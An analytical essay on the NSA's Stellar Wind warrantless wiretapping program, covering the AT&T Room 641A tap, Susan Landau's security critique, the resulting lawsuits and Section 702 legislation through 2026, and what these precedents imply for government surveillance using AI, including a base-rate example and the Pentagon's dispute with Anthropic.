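# Stellar Wind: the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program as a precedent for government surveillance with AI

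## Room 641A and Susan Landau's case against built-in wiretaps

Stellar Wind was a secret surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collect telephone and internet communications inside the United States without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required such orders for most foreign-intelligence wiretapping in the country. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or surveillance court, hears the government's applications for them in secret. Under Stellar Wind the NSA collected both content, meaning what people said or wrote, and metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and by what route. Bush renewed his order about every 45 days.

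Private companies owned the cables that carried these communications. The most detailed public evidence of how a company could hand over traffic comes from 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco, where AT&T occupied three floors. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician for more than 22 years, gathered several hundred pages of documents about the site before he retired in May 2004. Outside engineers later used them to work out how the tap operated.

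### How the tap worked

The internet consists of separate networks. An email from an AT&T customer to a Sprint customer has to cross from one company's network to the other's over a connection called a peering link. Folsom Street held many of these links. *Declaration of Dr. Brian Reid* (Reid, 2018) uses AT&T documents to list fourteen networks, including Sprint, Qwest and Level 3, that connected to AT&T's there, as well as two exchange points where many networks connect. Reid, a network engineer, was testifying without pay for plaintiffs who were suing the NSA.

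Klein described the physical layout in a January 2004 memo, which he later released with a new preface as *AT&T's Implementation of NSA Spying on American Citizens* (2005). Fibers entered on the eighth floor and ran down to routers on the seventh. In February 2003 AT&T cut into sixteen working peering links and rerouted them through a new seventh-floor cabinet of optical splitters, passive devices that divide the light in a fiber so that a full copy of the traffic goes down a second cable. One output continued to AT&T's equipment, so the traffic still reached its destination. The other ran down to Room 641A, a locked room on the sixth floor measuring about 24 by 48 feet. Klein explained in the memo that the links had to be cut because glass fiber does not leak its light, whereas copper wire gives off an electromagnetic field that an eavesdropper can pick up without touching the circuit.

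Room 641A contained Sun servers, Juniper routers and a Narus STA 6400 traffic analyzer. The analyzer searches both the content and the addresses of passing messages for anything that matches rules set by an operator. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2008), in *Risking Communications Security*, cite Narus's statement that such machines could capture 10 billion bits per second in real time. Traffic that matched the rules went over a dedicated line to an unnamed "central location."

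A splitter cannot read the messages that pass through it. Reid pointed out that the model in Klein's account does not use electricity; it divides the beam of light, and both halves carry every message. To select messages before copying them, AT&T would have had to put a computer in the path of all its traffic. Reid estimated that monitoring email inside a router would use about 90 percent of the router's capacity, so the only reasonable design is to copy the whole stream and sort it elsewhere.

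The same problem affects the line between content and metadata, which much of the program's legal treatment depended on. In an email, only a blank line separates the addresses from the text, and software cannot find that line until it has collected and reassembled the packets, the small pieces in which the message travels. Someone who wants only the "to" and "from" fields therefore has to capture some of the text too. The splitter could not separate a foreign suspect's messages from anyone else's, or addresses from text, so this had to be done by filtering afterwards.

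The evidence that Bellovin and colleagues assembled suggests that filtering does not exclude domestic communications very well. Services that look up the location of an internet address are often accurate to a few tens of miles, but they also make errors of hundreds, enough to put a computer on the wrong side of the Canadian or Mexican border. Some internet calls pass through a relay machine in a third place, so the visible address belongs to neither caller. Anonymizing tools such as Tor hide the addresses on purpose. Some purely domestic traffic also travels through Canada and back, and Reid noted that a router may send a message from San Francisco to Dallas by way of Tokyo. Bellovin and colleagues concluded that an intelligence agency was unlikely to avoid tapping domestic calls, whatever its intentions.

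The *Second Schulzrinne Declaration* disputes the wider claim that the NSA "almost certainly" copies all traffic on the circuits it monitors. Schulzrinne testified against Wikimedia in its suit over Upstream, the NSA's later collection from the internet backbone, and found no support for that claim in internet engineering. He was addressing what was technically feasible in a program whose equipment is classified. The Folsom Street documents specify splitters, so his objection does not apply to the copying there, but it is a good reason not to assume that later programs used the same design.

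### What Klein saw and what others inferred

Klein saw less himself than the story that grew up around his account suggests. In Frontline's *Mark Klein*, an interview from January 2007, he recalled a summer 2002 email announcing a visitor from the NSA, and said he opened the door when the man arrived. He later worked on the splitter cabinet and connected circuits to it. He entered Room 641A once, by accident, for about two minutes, when a colleague with access went to fetch a part. He saw rows of humming cabinets like those at any other telecommunications site, with nothing marked NSA, and could not see inside them. He knew only from talk at work that the colleague held an NSA clearance.

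"Study Group 3, LGX/Splitter Wiring, San Francisco," a 60-page AT&T Labs paper from December 2002, lists the equipment and shows cables running from the splitter cabinet to a "Secure Room." Two papers from January 2003 give the procedure for cutting splitters into live circuits and name the links. An AT&T security director testified that the documents are authentic, which makes them the firmest part of the public evidence. Klein's interpretation of them was less reliable. In his 2004 memo he tied the room to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project then in the news. By December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the warrantless wiretapping, he believed he had found part of something much larger.

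J. Scott Marcus, who had designed large data networks and advised the Federal Communications Commission on internet technology, analyzed Klein's documents as an expert for the customers suing AT&T. The judge in *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al* (2007) unsealed his declaration and Klein's that October. Marcus concluded that the equipment copied "all, or substantially all," of the traffic AT&T exchanged with other networks in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also observed that the designers had not tried to exclude links that carried mostly domestic data when they chose where to split the fiber. A tap meant only for foreign communications could have been placed where the undersea cables come ashore.

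His national estimate required more inference. According to *AT&T's Role in Dragnet Surveillance of Millions of Its Customers*, a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group behind the lawsuit, the evidence fitted 15 to 20 similar sites. That was considerably more than international traffic alone would have required, and it implied that AT&T had diverted "probably well over half" of its purely domestic traffic. The documents point to similar rooms in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. But that fraction depends on the number of sites, which nobody outside had counted, and on how much domestic traffic crosses between companies. Reid, who was on the same side of the argument, noted that the peering links carried neither messages between AT&T customers nor ordinary telephone calls through the building's voice switches. Klein's claim that the tap covered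 "the entire Internet" goes too far. Even with these doubts, it seems clear to me that the tap took in large amounts of domestic traffic, because the links to Sprint and Qwest carried it.

The government has never confirmed what the NSA kept from Room 641A, which rules the analyzer ran, or which legal authority the room operated under. The dates fit Stellar Wind, but they are only circumstantial evidence of a connection. AT&T said in June 2006 that it could not legally comment. Reid wrote that the plaintiffs' messages were "certainly in the possession of the NSA" until the analysis ended. That follows only if the NSA, rather than AT&T, controlled the machines in the room. The access rules suggest that it did, but no official has said so.

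### Landau's argument

Most critics of the room objected on grounds of privacy. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who was then an engineer at Sun Microsystems, asked whether such systems make a country safer. She was one of the six authors of the 2008 paper, with Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Peter Neumann and Jennifer Rexford, and she developed the case at length in her book *Surveillance or Security?* (MIT Press). It runs roughly as follows:

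1. Interception built into a network is a permanent capability. It stays in place after the emergency that justified it has passed.
2. The capability serves whoever controls it, and a dishonest insider or a foreign state can gain control.
3. Government, business and essential services use the same networks as the suspects, so a captured wiretap exposes them as well.
4. Built-in interception can therefore cost a country more security than it gains.

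Her co-authors made the same point more plainly. Bellovin, in *The Dangers of the Protect America Act* (2008), called a wiretap an intentional breach of security, though possibly a desirable or even necessary one. Blaze, in *They're tapping phone lines. They know that may be allowed*, wrote that the risks should worry police and security officials at least as much as civil liberties advocates.

Landau objects to the way governments build access for wiretaps, not to wiretapping under legal authority. The 2008 paper credits wiretaps with catching criminals and spies, and with deterring terrorists, who fear eavesdroppers, from making full use of modern communications. It also acknowledges that collecting on American soil avoids one risk of placing NSA equipment in another country's network, where the host may demand a share of the intelligence or the right to inspect the installation.

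The weak point is the comparison in the conclusion. Bellovin and colleagues wrote only that the loss "could well be greater than the gain," and they did not estimate the gain. The two are hard to compare because agencies keep their successes secret and victims may never discover that someone has taken over a tap. I read the argument as showing that officials had failed to account for a serious risk, but not that the risk always outweighs the gain.

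The paper's immediate target was the Protect America Act of August 2007, a forerunner of Section 702, the 2008 addition to FISA that lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The act dropped the warrant requirement for communications between people in the United States and people whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad. The NSA had not disclosed how it would collect these communications, so the authors took the AT&T room as the likely model.

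Landau and her co-authors worried most about how the room changed the phone company's role. An ordinary wiretap warrant names a particular line or account, and the phone company installs the tap, so its staff know whose line it is and can notice a mistake. At Folsom Street, as the researchers understood it, AT&T handed over the whole stream and the intelligence agency chose what to take from it. That left "little recourse in cases where mistakes are made." They added that the NSA would probably reuse equipment it had already deployed overseas, which foreign services might have had a chance to study.

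This raises three practical questions for the builders of any such system: who controls it and whether a single organization can change the rules for selecting and keeping traffic, how it limits what it collects, and how it logs its use. Landau and her coauthors wanted "two-person control," with the phone company taking an active part in design and operation. To limit collection, they recommended tapping only the points where international cables enter the country, which they counted at roughly 25, and discarding Americans' traffic before processing it. They also wanted full audit records and reviewers from a different branch of government, who would regularly ask what had gone wrong lately, including failures that staff had already fixed.

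If the documents and Klein's account are right, Room 641A does badly on the first two questions, because ordinary AT&T technicians could not enter and the splitters were on links full of domestic traffic. The public evidence contains nothing about logging.

Even a lawful wiretapping program can have badly flawed logging. The FBI used a suite of software called DCS 3000 to manage wiretaps in criminal investigations. FBI documents released through a lawsuit showed that its users shared a single login, and that the bureau relied on a handwritten sheet to record who was using it at a given time. The paper cited Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, who had used his authorized access to bureau computers to follow the investigation of him.

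### The argument tested in Greece and against Salt Typhoon

The strongest evidence for Landau's second premise comes from Athens. In the summer of 2004, just before the Olympic Games, intruders switched on wiretapping modules inside Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The modules had arrived with a routine system update. Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, so it had the functions without the management software that sets up and logs taps. The intruders also installed a rootkit, a program that hid their changes from the company. When a tapped phone was in use, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 anonymous prepaid mobile phones.

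The intruders tapped more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and members of the opposition. Bellovin and colleagues write that the taps lasted ten months. Their source, the 2007 article "The Athens Affair" by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, describes taps that ran from August 2004 until Vodafone removed the rogue software in March 2005, which is closer to seven. Nobody had publicly identified the culprits by 2008. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official of the American embassy in Athens, whose guilt would mean that the foreign state behind the taps was an ally.

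A defender of built-in wiretaps could argue, with some justification, that Vodafone's real failure was the missing management software, and that a complete system would have recorded the taps. But the rootkit was designed to defeat that kind of record, and Vodafone was carrying the risk of a capability it had never asked for. In an Italian case that involved no outside intruder, police arrested a number of Telecom Italia employees for illegal wiretapping that included attempts at blackmail.

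The American case came two decades later. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for China, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. On November 13 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of this. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information" subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. By the end of December the White House counted nine American carriers among the victims.

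That last theft is close to the danger described in the 2008 paper, a system that would let opponents "see the US's intelligence interests." A foreign service that knows whom the FBI is tapping can tell which of its agents to pull out. Some accounts of the affair went further than the November statement. The two agencies did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap functions to listen to calls, as the intruders in Athens did, or had got in through those functions. In an August 2025 advisory, American and allied agencies described Chinese state hackers entering networks around the world through known, unrepaired flaws in routers and similar equipment. Carriers with no wiretap systems would still have lost their call records to such an intruder. Salt Typhoon supports the claim that wiretap systems attract foreign spies and hold secrets worth stealing, but it is weaker evidence that those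 systems give intruders a way in.

Neither case involved a splitter. A splitter is a passive optical device that nobody can switch on from abroad, so an attacker at Folsom Street would have had to attack the analyzer or the line leading out of the room. There is no public evidence that anyone did. The comparison with Athens does apply to the machines behind the splitter, where one set of rules controlled access to the traffic on sixteen links.

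### The objection from the police

Police and prosecutors answer that a court order is of little use if the company cannot carry it out. Congress accepted this argument in 1994, when it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their digital networks. In February 2011 Valerie Caproni, then the FBI's general counsel, told a House subcommittee that the bureau was "going dark," meaning that it had the legal authority to intercept communications on newer internet services but often lacked the technical ability. Landau testified at the same hearing.

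She replies in part that investigators have gained more from modern communications than they have lost. Phones and online services produce records of contacts and movements that no detective in the 1970s could have obtained. The 2008 paper describes how researchers at AT&T, using a 300-terabyte database of call records, could recognize a person who had changed telephone numbers by the pattern of numbers that person called. This is an effective answer to the police, but it is in tension with the rest of her case, because the same paper calls access to such records a major privacy risk and warns against using them to choose wiretap targets without close review.

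In articles published in 2013 and 2014 with Bellovin, Blaze and Sandy Clark, Landau proposed an alternative to built-in wiretaps: police with a warrant should break into the suspect's own device through flaws that already exist in its software. This costs more per suspect than a built-in tap and is difficult to do to a whole population, which they considered an advantage. However, it gives police a reason to keep flaws secret, and an unrepaired flaw endangers everyone who runs the same software. Landau and her coauthors therefore proposed that police should normally report a flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they learn of it, and use it only until the repair arrives. Hacking devices this way may be workable for a large agency with skilled staff, but a small police department would need outside help for nearly every tap, whereas with a built-in system it only has to serve an order on the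 phone company.

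## How the press, the courts and Congress responded

Stellar Wind ran for more than four years before the public learned of any part of it. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of *The New York Times* had most of a story by late 2004, but the paper held it for about a year.

### What the newspapers found

According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the *New York Times* reporters learned about the program in 2004. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later told *Newsweek* that he was one of their sources. Administration officials, including White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales, met with the paper and argued that publication would harm national security, and the *Times* agreed to wait. Its executive editor, Bill Keller, acknowledged in 2006 that a draft had existed before the November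 2004 presidential election.

The first article appeared on December 16, 2005. Lichtblau later wrote that the editors went ahead partly because they had learned how high in the administration doubts about the program's legality had reached. Risen also had a book containing the story due out in January. Lichtblau and Risen reported that the NSA had monitored the international calls of "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of people inside the United States without warrants. They made one important error, attributing a partial suspension of the program in 2004 to a judge's concerns when the cause was a revolt at the Justice Department. That March the department's leaders had refused to certify the program as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush gave way on part of it.

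President Bush confirmed part of the story the next day. He acknowledged intercepting the international communications of people with "known links" to al Qaeda. He did not mention the bulk collection of telephone and email metadata, which he had authorized in the same orders.

On May 11, 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA had built a database of the telephone records of tens of millions of Americans, using data from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth denied that they had contracted with the NSA to supply the records, and at the end of June the paper said it could not confirm that they had. The government neither confirmed nor denied that the database existed.

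Mark Klein, the AT&T technician, had documents but found it harder than the *Times*'s sources to get his story published. He came forward only after the December article, and Cosmonaut's *One Man’s War on the Surveillance State* (2025), a review of his memoir, describes repeated approaches to newspapers and public officials. The *Los Angeles Times* worked on his story and dropped it. Its editor, Dean Baquet, confirmed speaking with the director of national intelligence but denied that government pressure had affected his decision. In early 2006 Klein went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and, as EFF recalls, asked, "Do you folks care about privacy?" The *Times* reported on his documents that April, after EFF had filed them in court under seal, and *Wired News* published some of them in May.

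### A name for part of the program

The White House began using the name "Terrorist Surveillance Program" about five weeks after the first article. The earliest official use that the Office of the Inspector General could find was in a press release of January 22, 2006. Bush used the name in a speech the next day. The conservative website NewsMax had used it a month before the press release.

The name covered only what Bush had already confirmed. An official could therefore make a statement about "the program" that was defensible under this narrow definition, while listeners who didn't know about the rest thought it covered everything. Gonzales, by then attorney general, made such statements to the Senate Judiciary Committee on February 6, 2006. Senator Charles Schumer asked whether James Comey, the former deputy attorney general, had objected to the program. Gonzales answered that there had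 been no serious disagreement about the program the President had confirmed. He also told Senator Patrick Leahy that he had outlined what the President had authorized, "and that is all that he has authorized." In fact, the same presidential orders covered two more kinds of collection.

This account held up until May 2007, when Comey told the committee about a confrontation during the revolt of March 2004. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, had gone to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital room and failed to persuade him to approve the program over Comey's objections. Gonzales first told reporters that Comey was talking about the program the President had confirmed, then had a spokesperson withdraw the remark. In July he testified that the dispute was about "other intelligence activities." Senators Russ Feingold and Sheldon Whitehouse, who had received classified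 briefings, accused him of misleading the committee. On August 1 Gonzales acknowledged in a letter that Bush had authorized several activities in one order.

The Office of the Inspector General concluded that Gonzales had committed no crime and had not meant to mislead Congress, but that his testimony was inaccurate and had misled people, including some who knew about the program. The Justice Department had objected to part of the content collection too. The finding on intent is generous, since Leahy had sent Gonzales the questions before the July hearing. Some of the blame belongs to the White House, which had refused to brief even the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat, so they were questioning Gonzales about a program whose outline they did not know.

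The wider program stayed officially secret until December 21, 2013, when the director of national intelligence declassified its existence, according to a Justice Department notice reproduced by The Black Vault. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had begun releasing the agency's documents six months earlier. *The New York Times* had to sue before the government released the full classified report on the program that the inspectors general of five agencies had completed in 2009, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced that the government had declassified only part of it.

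### The lawsuits

Dozens of lawsuits followed the disclosures, and two legal doctrines stopped most of them. The first, standing, requires plaintiffs in federal court to show a concrete injury of their own. Here they had to show that the NSA had intercepted their communications, but its list of targets was secret. The second, the state secrets privilege, lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot continue without it. Together the doctrines could defeat almost any plaintiff, because the evidence needed to prove standing was usually evidence the government could withhold.

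EFF sued AT&T in January 2006 in *Hepting v. AT&T*. That July, Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the program's existence was hardly a secret after Bush had described it, and that AT&T's help was practically public knowledge. But he would not make AT&T disclose whether it had supplied call records, because the government had never confirmed this. What Bush had chosen to disclose in his radio address therefore limited what the court would examine. The case was on appeal when Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008. Walker dismissed it the next year, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

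The American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in Detroit on behalf of journalists, scholars and lawyers who regularly spoke with people abroad. In August 2006 Judge Anna Diggs Taylor ruled in *ACLU v. NSA* that the warrantless interception violated FISA and the Constitution, and she ordered the NSA to stop it. She relied on the government's public admissions. The government had made none about data mining, so she dismissed that claim under the state secrets privilege. In July 2007 the Sixth Circuit appeals court voted two to one to throw out her ruling. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not show that the NSA had listened to any of them. The dissenting judge would have found the program illegal.

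One group of plaintiffs did have evidence. In 2004 the Treasury Department had accidentally given lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, a top-secret document that they understood to record surveillance of their calls. The FBI took the document back, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the state secrets privilege barred them from describing it from memory. They rebuilt their case from public statements. In March 2010 Judge Walker ruled that the government had wiretapped them without a warrant in violation of FISA, and he later awarded two of the charity's lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment in 2012 because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from that kind of damages claim.

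In September 2008, EFF got around the companies' new immunity by suing the government and its officials in *Jewel v. NSA*. Walker dismissed the case in 2010, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2011. Another judge, Jeffrey White, then ruled against the customers on standing and state secrets. He held that Klein could not testify from his own knowledge about what happened inside Room 641A, which was fair given what Klein had seen. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021 that the customers had not proved standing. In March 2022, the Supreme Court decided in *FBI v. Fazaga* that FISA does not displace the state secrets privilege, rejecting an argument that both Walker and White had accepted and that had allowed these cases to continue. The Court declined to hear *Jewel* that June.

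Two trial judges, Taylor and Walker, held that the President's program was illegal, and appeals courts overturned both rulings on grounds that left the question of legality open. No appeals court ever ruled that the program was lawful. The outcome depended heavily on proof, as a later case shows. After Snowden leaked a secret order for Verizon's call records, the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had collected records of its calls. In 2015 the Second Circuit appeals court ruled that this bulk collection, by then operating under court orders, went beyond what Congress had authorized. Congress ended the collection in its existing form that June.

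### From presidential orders to court orders

Between July 2004 and January 2007, the surveillance court brought the program under its authority one kind of collection at a time. Email metadata came first, after the Justice Department's revolt. David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, resisted the court's involvement. James Baker, who ran the office that handled FISA applications, recalled him saying, "We are one bomb away from getting rid of this obnoxious Court."

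Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly signed the order on July 14, 2004. It rested on FISA's rules for pen registers, devices that record the addressing information of a communication but not its contents. Investigators had normally used these devices on a particular suspect's line or account. The government wanted to apply the same rules to email in bulk, and admitted that the "overwhelming majority" of the messages would have nothing to do with terrorism. It argued that contact chaining, which means following a suspect address's contacts and then their contacts, would not work without the whole collection. Kollar-Kotelly accepted this but limited the searches. Analysts could start only from addresses chosen by NSA officials rather than a judge. Each choice required a "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a terrorist link, which could not be based solely on activity protected by the First Amendment,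 and the NSA had to log every search.

The NSA violated the order from the day it took effect by collecting data outside the limits the agency had proposed. Kollar-Kotelly found that the violations came from "deliberate actions by NSA personnel" rather than technical faults. The NSA's inspector general could not determine how much data the agency had wrongly collected. Kollar-Kotelly renewed the order anyway and required a report every 30 days.

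The government next brought its collection of telephone records under the surveillance court, as a direct result of press attention. Steven Bradbury, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions on the law bind the executive branch, knew that *USA Today* was asking about the records. The government applied to the court twelve days after the newspaper published its article, and the court approved the application the following day, May 24, 2006. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allows the FBI to demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The order covered even purely local calls, though the NSA expected to analyze only about one record in four million. The order was secret, and the public did not see one like it for seven years.

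In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the NSA had been comparing the records every day with an "alert list" containing thousands of numbers that had never met the required standard. The agency had done this since 2006 and had described the process inaccurately to the court. It said it had thought the standard applied only to "archived" data, an interpretation that the court said "strains credulity." The government also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. In March the court concluded that a critical part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively." It ordered the NSA to seek approval for each search, except in emergencies, but let the collection continue because the government called it vital. The NSA regained its normal access that September.

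The Office of the Inspector General still thought court supervision was better than none, and argued that the administration should have sought it well before 2004. That seems right, since the court imposed rules, logs and deadlines that the President's orders had lacked. But the judges learned of both sets of violations from the government itself, and they learned of the second only after more than two years. A court has few ways to find such errors sooner when it hears from only one side and cannot inspect the surveillance systems.

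Surveillance of content was the hardest part of the program to bring under the court's authority. FISA required a judge to find probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each telephone number or email address. In December 2006 the government asked the court to approve surveillance of broad categories and let NSA officials choose the particular numbers and addresses. Judge Malcolm Howard agreed in January 2007 for people abroad but refused for people inside the United States, and the last presidential authorization expired on February 1. When the order came up for renewal, Judge Roger Vinson rejected this reading of FISA. He wrote that Congress had meant judges to be an "external check" on the executive, and that the court could not hand their role to the NSA. In May he approved a narrower arrangement, under which the agency monitored only a fraction of the foreign numbers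 and addresses it wanted.

### The 2008 law and company immunity

The administration went to Congress, which passed the Protect America Act in August 2007. The act lifted the warrant requirement for targets abroad and expired after about six months. The FISA Amendments Act replaced it in July 2008. Under its central provision, Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify collection for a year at a time. The surveillance court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data, but does not approve individual foreign targets.

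The act also ended the suits against telephone companies. A court had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had helped with a program the President authorized after September 11 to prevent terrorist attacks, and that the company had been told in writing that the program was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the program had been legal. Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency and that punishing them would discourage companies from helping in the next one. Klein went to Washington in 2007 to lobby against immunity. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove the immunity provision, then passed the bill 69 to 28.

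There is a good case that the law restored oversight. It brought the surveillance court and Congress back into a process that the White House had run alone, and it would expire unless Congress voted to renew it. The government now needed an individual court order to target Americans abroad from inside the United States, whereas before it had needed only the attorney general's approval. The law also ordered the inspectors general to review Stellar Wind, which is why so much is now known about the program.

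There is also a strong case that Congress ratified the program. Stellar Wind's content collection was supposed to be limited to communications involving al Qaeda and its affiliates. Section 702 lets the government target any foreigner abroad if a significant purpose is to obtain foreign intelligence, and the Office of the Inspector General acknowledged that this authority was broader than Stellar Wind's. Congress also let the NSA choose targets without a judge's prior approval, which Vinson had refused to allow.

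Each reading is accurate about part of what Congress did. Congress restored supervision of the surveillance rules but no longer required a judge to approve each foreign target. By granting the companies immunity, it also closed the most promising route to a public ruling on what they and the President had done. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that the plaintiffs challenging Section 702 itself lacked standing.

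### Section 702 since 2008

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main dispute in recent years has been over the communications of Americans that the NSA collects when a foreign target calls or writes to them. The FBI can search that material for an American's name without a warrant. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212-212 tie, and Congress renewed the law for only two years.

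A further extension carried Section 702 to June 12, 2026. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and support among Democrats collapsed. On June 5 seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected a short-term extension on June 11 and left for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The vote was 198 to 218, and Section 702 expired the next day for the first time.

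Collection has continued under existing court orders, which allow the NSA and other agencies to keep collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The expiry date has still given opponents some leverage, because the government will need a new law by then.

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses starting in January, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties tried to renew it before the new Congress took over. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted a vote before January because "it's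 going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposed any renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

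## What the case shows about government surveillance with AI

Stellar Wind collected far more than the NSA's limited number of analysts could read. Computers could follow chains of contacts automatically, but a person had to work out what a message meant.

Language models remove much of that limit. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each email needs more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years, to read a million of them. A million emails of 150 words come to roughly 200 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. At a dollar per million tokens, a model can read them all for $200. A model can also connect records that were never designed to be linked, such as a location history, a list of purchases and a social media account under another name.

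David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical." This slightly overstates the change, since AT&T's researchers were recognizing people by their calling patterns before 2008. The larger change is that AI can do the reading and interpretation that used to require staff.

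### Data the government can buy

Much of the data for such profiles can be bought. Phone apps and advertising companies pass location histories, browsing records and other personal details to data brokers, who sell them. Officials call such data "commercially available information."

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs one to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Government lawyers have read that decision as covering only data the government forces a company to hand over. Brokers sell their data voluntarily, and anyone else could buy it, so on this view a purchase is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. A federal privacy law bars phone and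 internet companies from giving the government customer records without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers.

The NSA has bought a kind of data that Stellar Wind also collected. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the agency's director confirmed that it bought metadata on Americans' internet connections, including purely domestic ones. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a bill requiring a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

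*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) treats purchased data and Americans' messages collected under Section 702 as two parts of the same problem, because the government can use AI to search both without a warrant. Scott, who works at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to close both gaps before it renewed Section 702.

### A hypothetical search for terrorists

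Inexpensive analysis may still be too inaccurate to be useful. Suppose an agency runs an AI system over the records of 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are real targets. The system catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

- True flags: 0.99 × 3,000 = 2,970
- False flags: 0.001 × 299,997,000 = about 300,000
- Share of flags that are right: 2,970 ÷ 302,970 = about 1 percent

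Almost everyone the system flags is innocent, because there are 100,000 innocent people for every target. One investigator spending an hour on each flag would need about 150 working years to check the list. Stellar Wind had a similar problem, and FBI surveys found that few of its leads had been useful.

Better models would help, mainly by wrongly flagging fewer people. Catching every target instead of 99 percent would add only 30 names. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags to 0.001 percent would reduce them to about 3,000, and half of all flags would then be correct. A second AI system could also review the first one's list, though it would help only if it made different mistakes.

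Other problems would remain even with a better model. The agency could not be sure of the system's real error rates, because there are few confirmed terrorists to test it on. If a broker has linked a phone to the wrong person, a better model will still attribute the phone's activity to that person. And people on a secret list have no way to correct mistakes about them.

The arithmetic is much less reassuring for political dissenters. Suppose the same system looks for people who attended protests, and 3 million of the 300 million did. With the same error rates, about 91 percent of the people it flags would have attended one. AI surveillance may therefore work better against a large political movement than against a few terrorists, and greater accuracy makes that danger worse.

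### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon, which includes the NSA and is called the Department of War by the Trump administration, clashed with its AI supplier Anthropic over this kind of surveillance. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

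Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." The company also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

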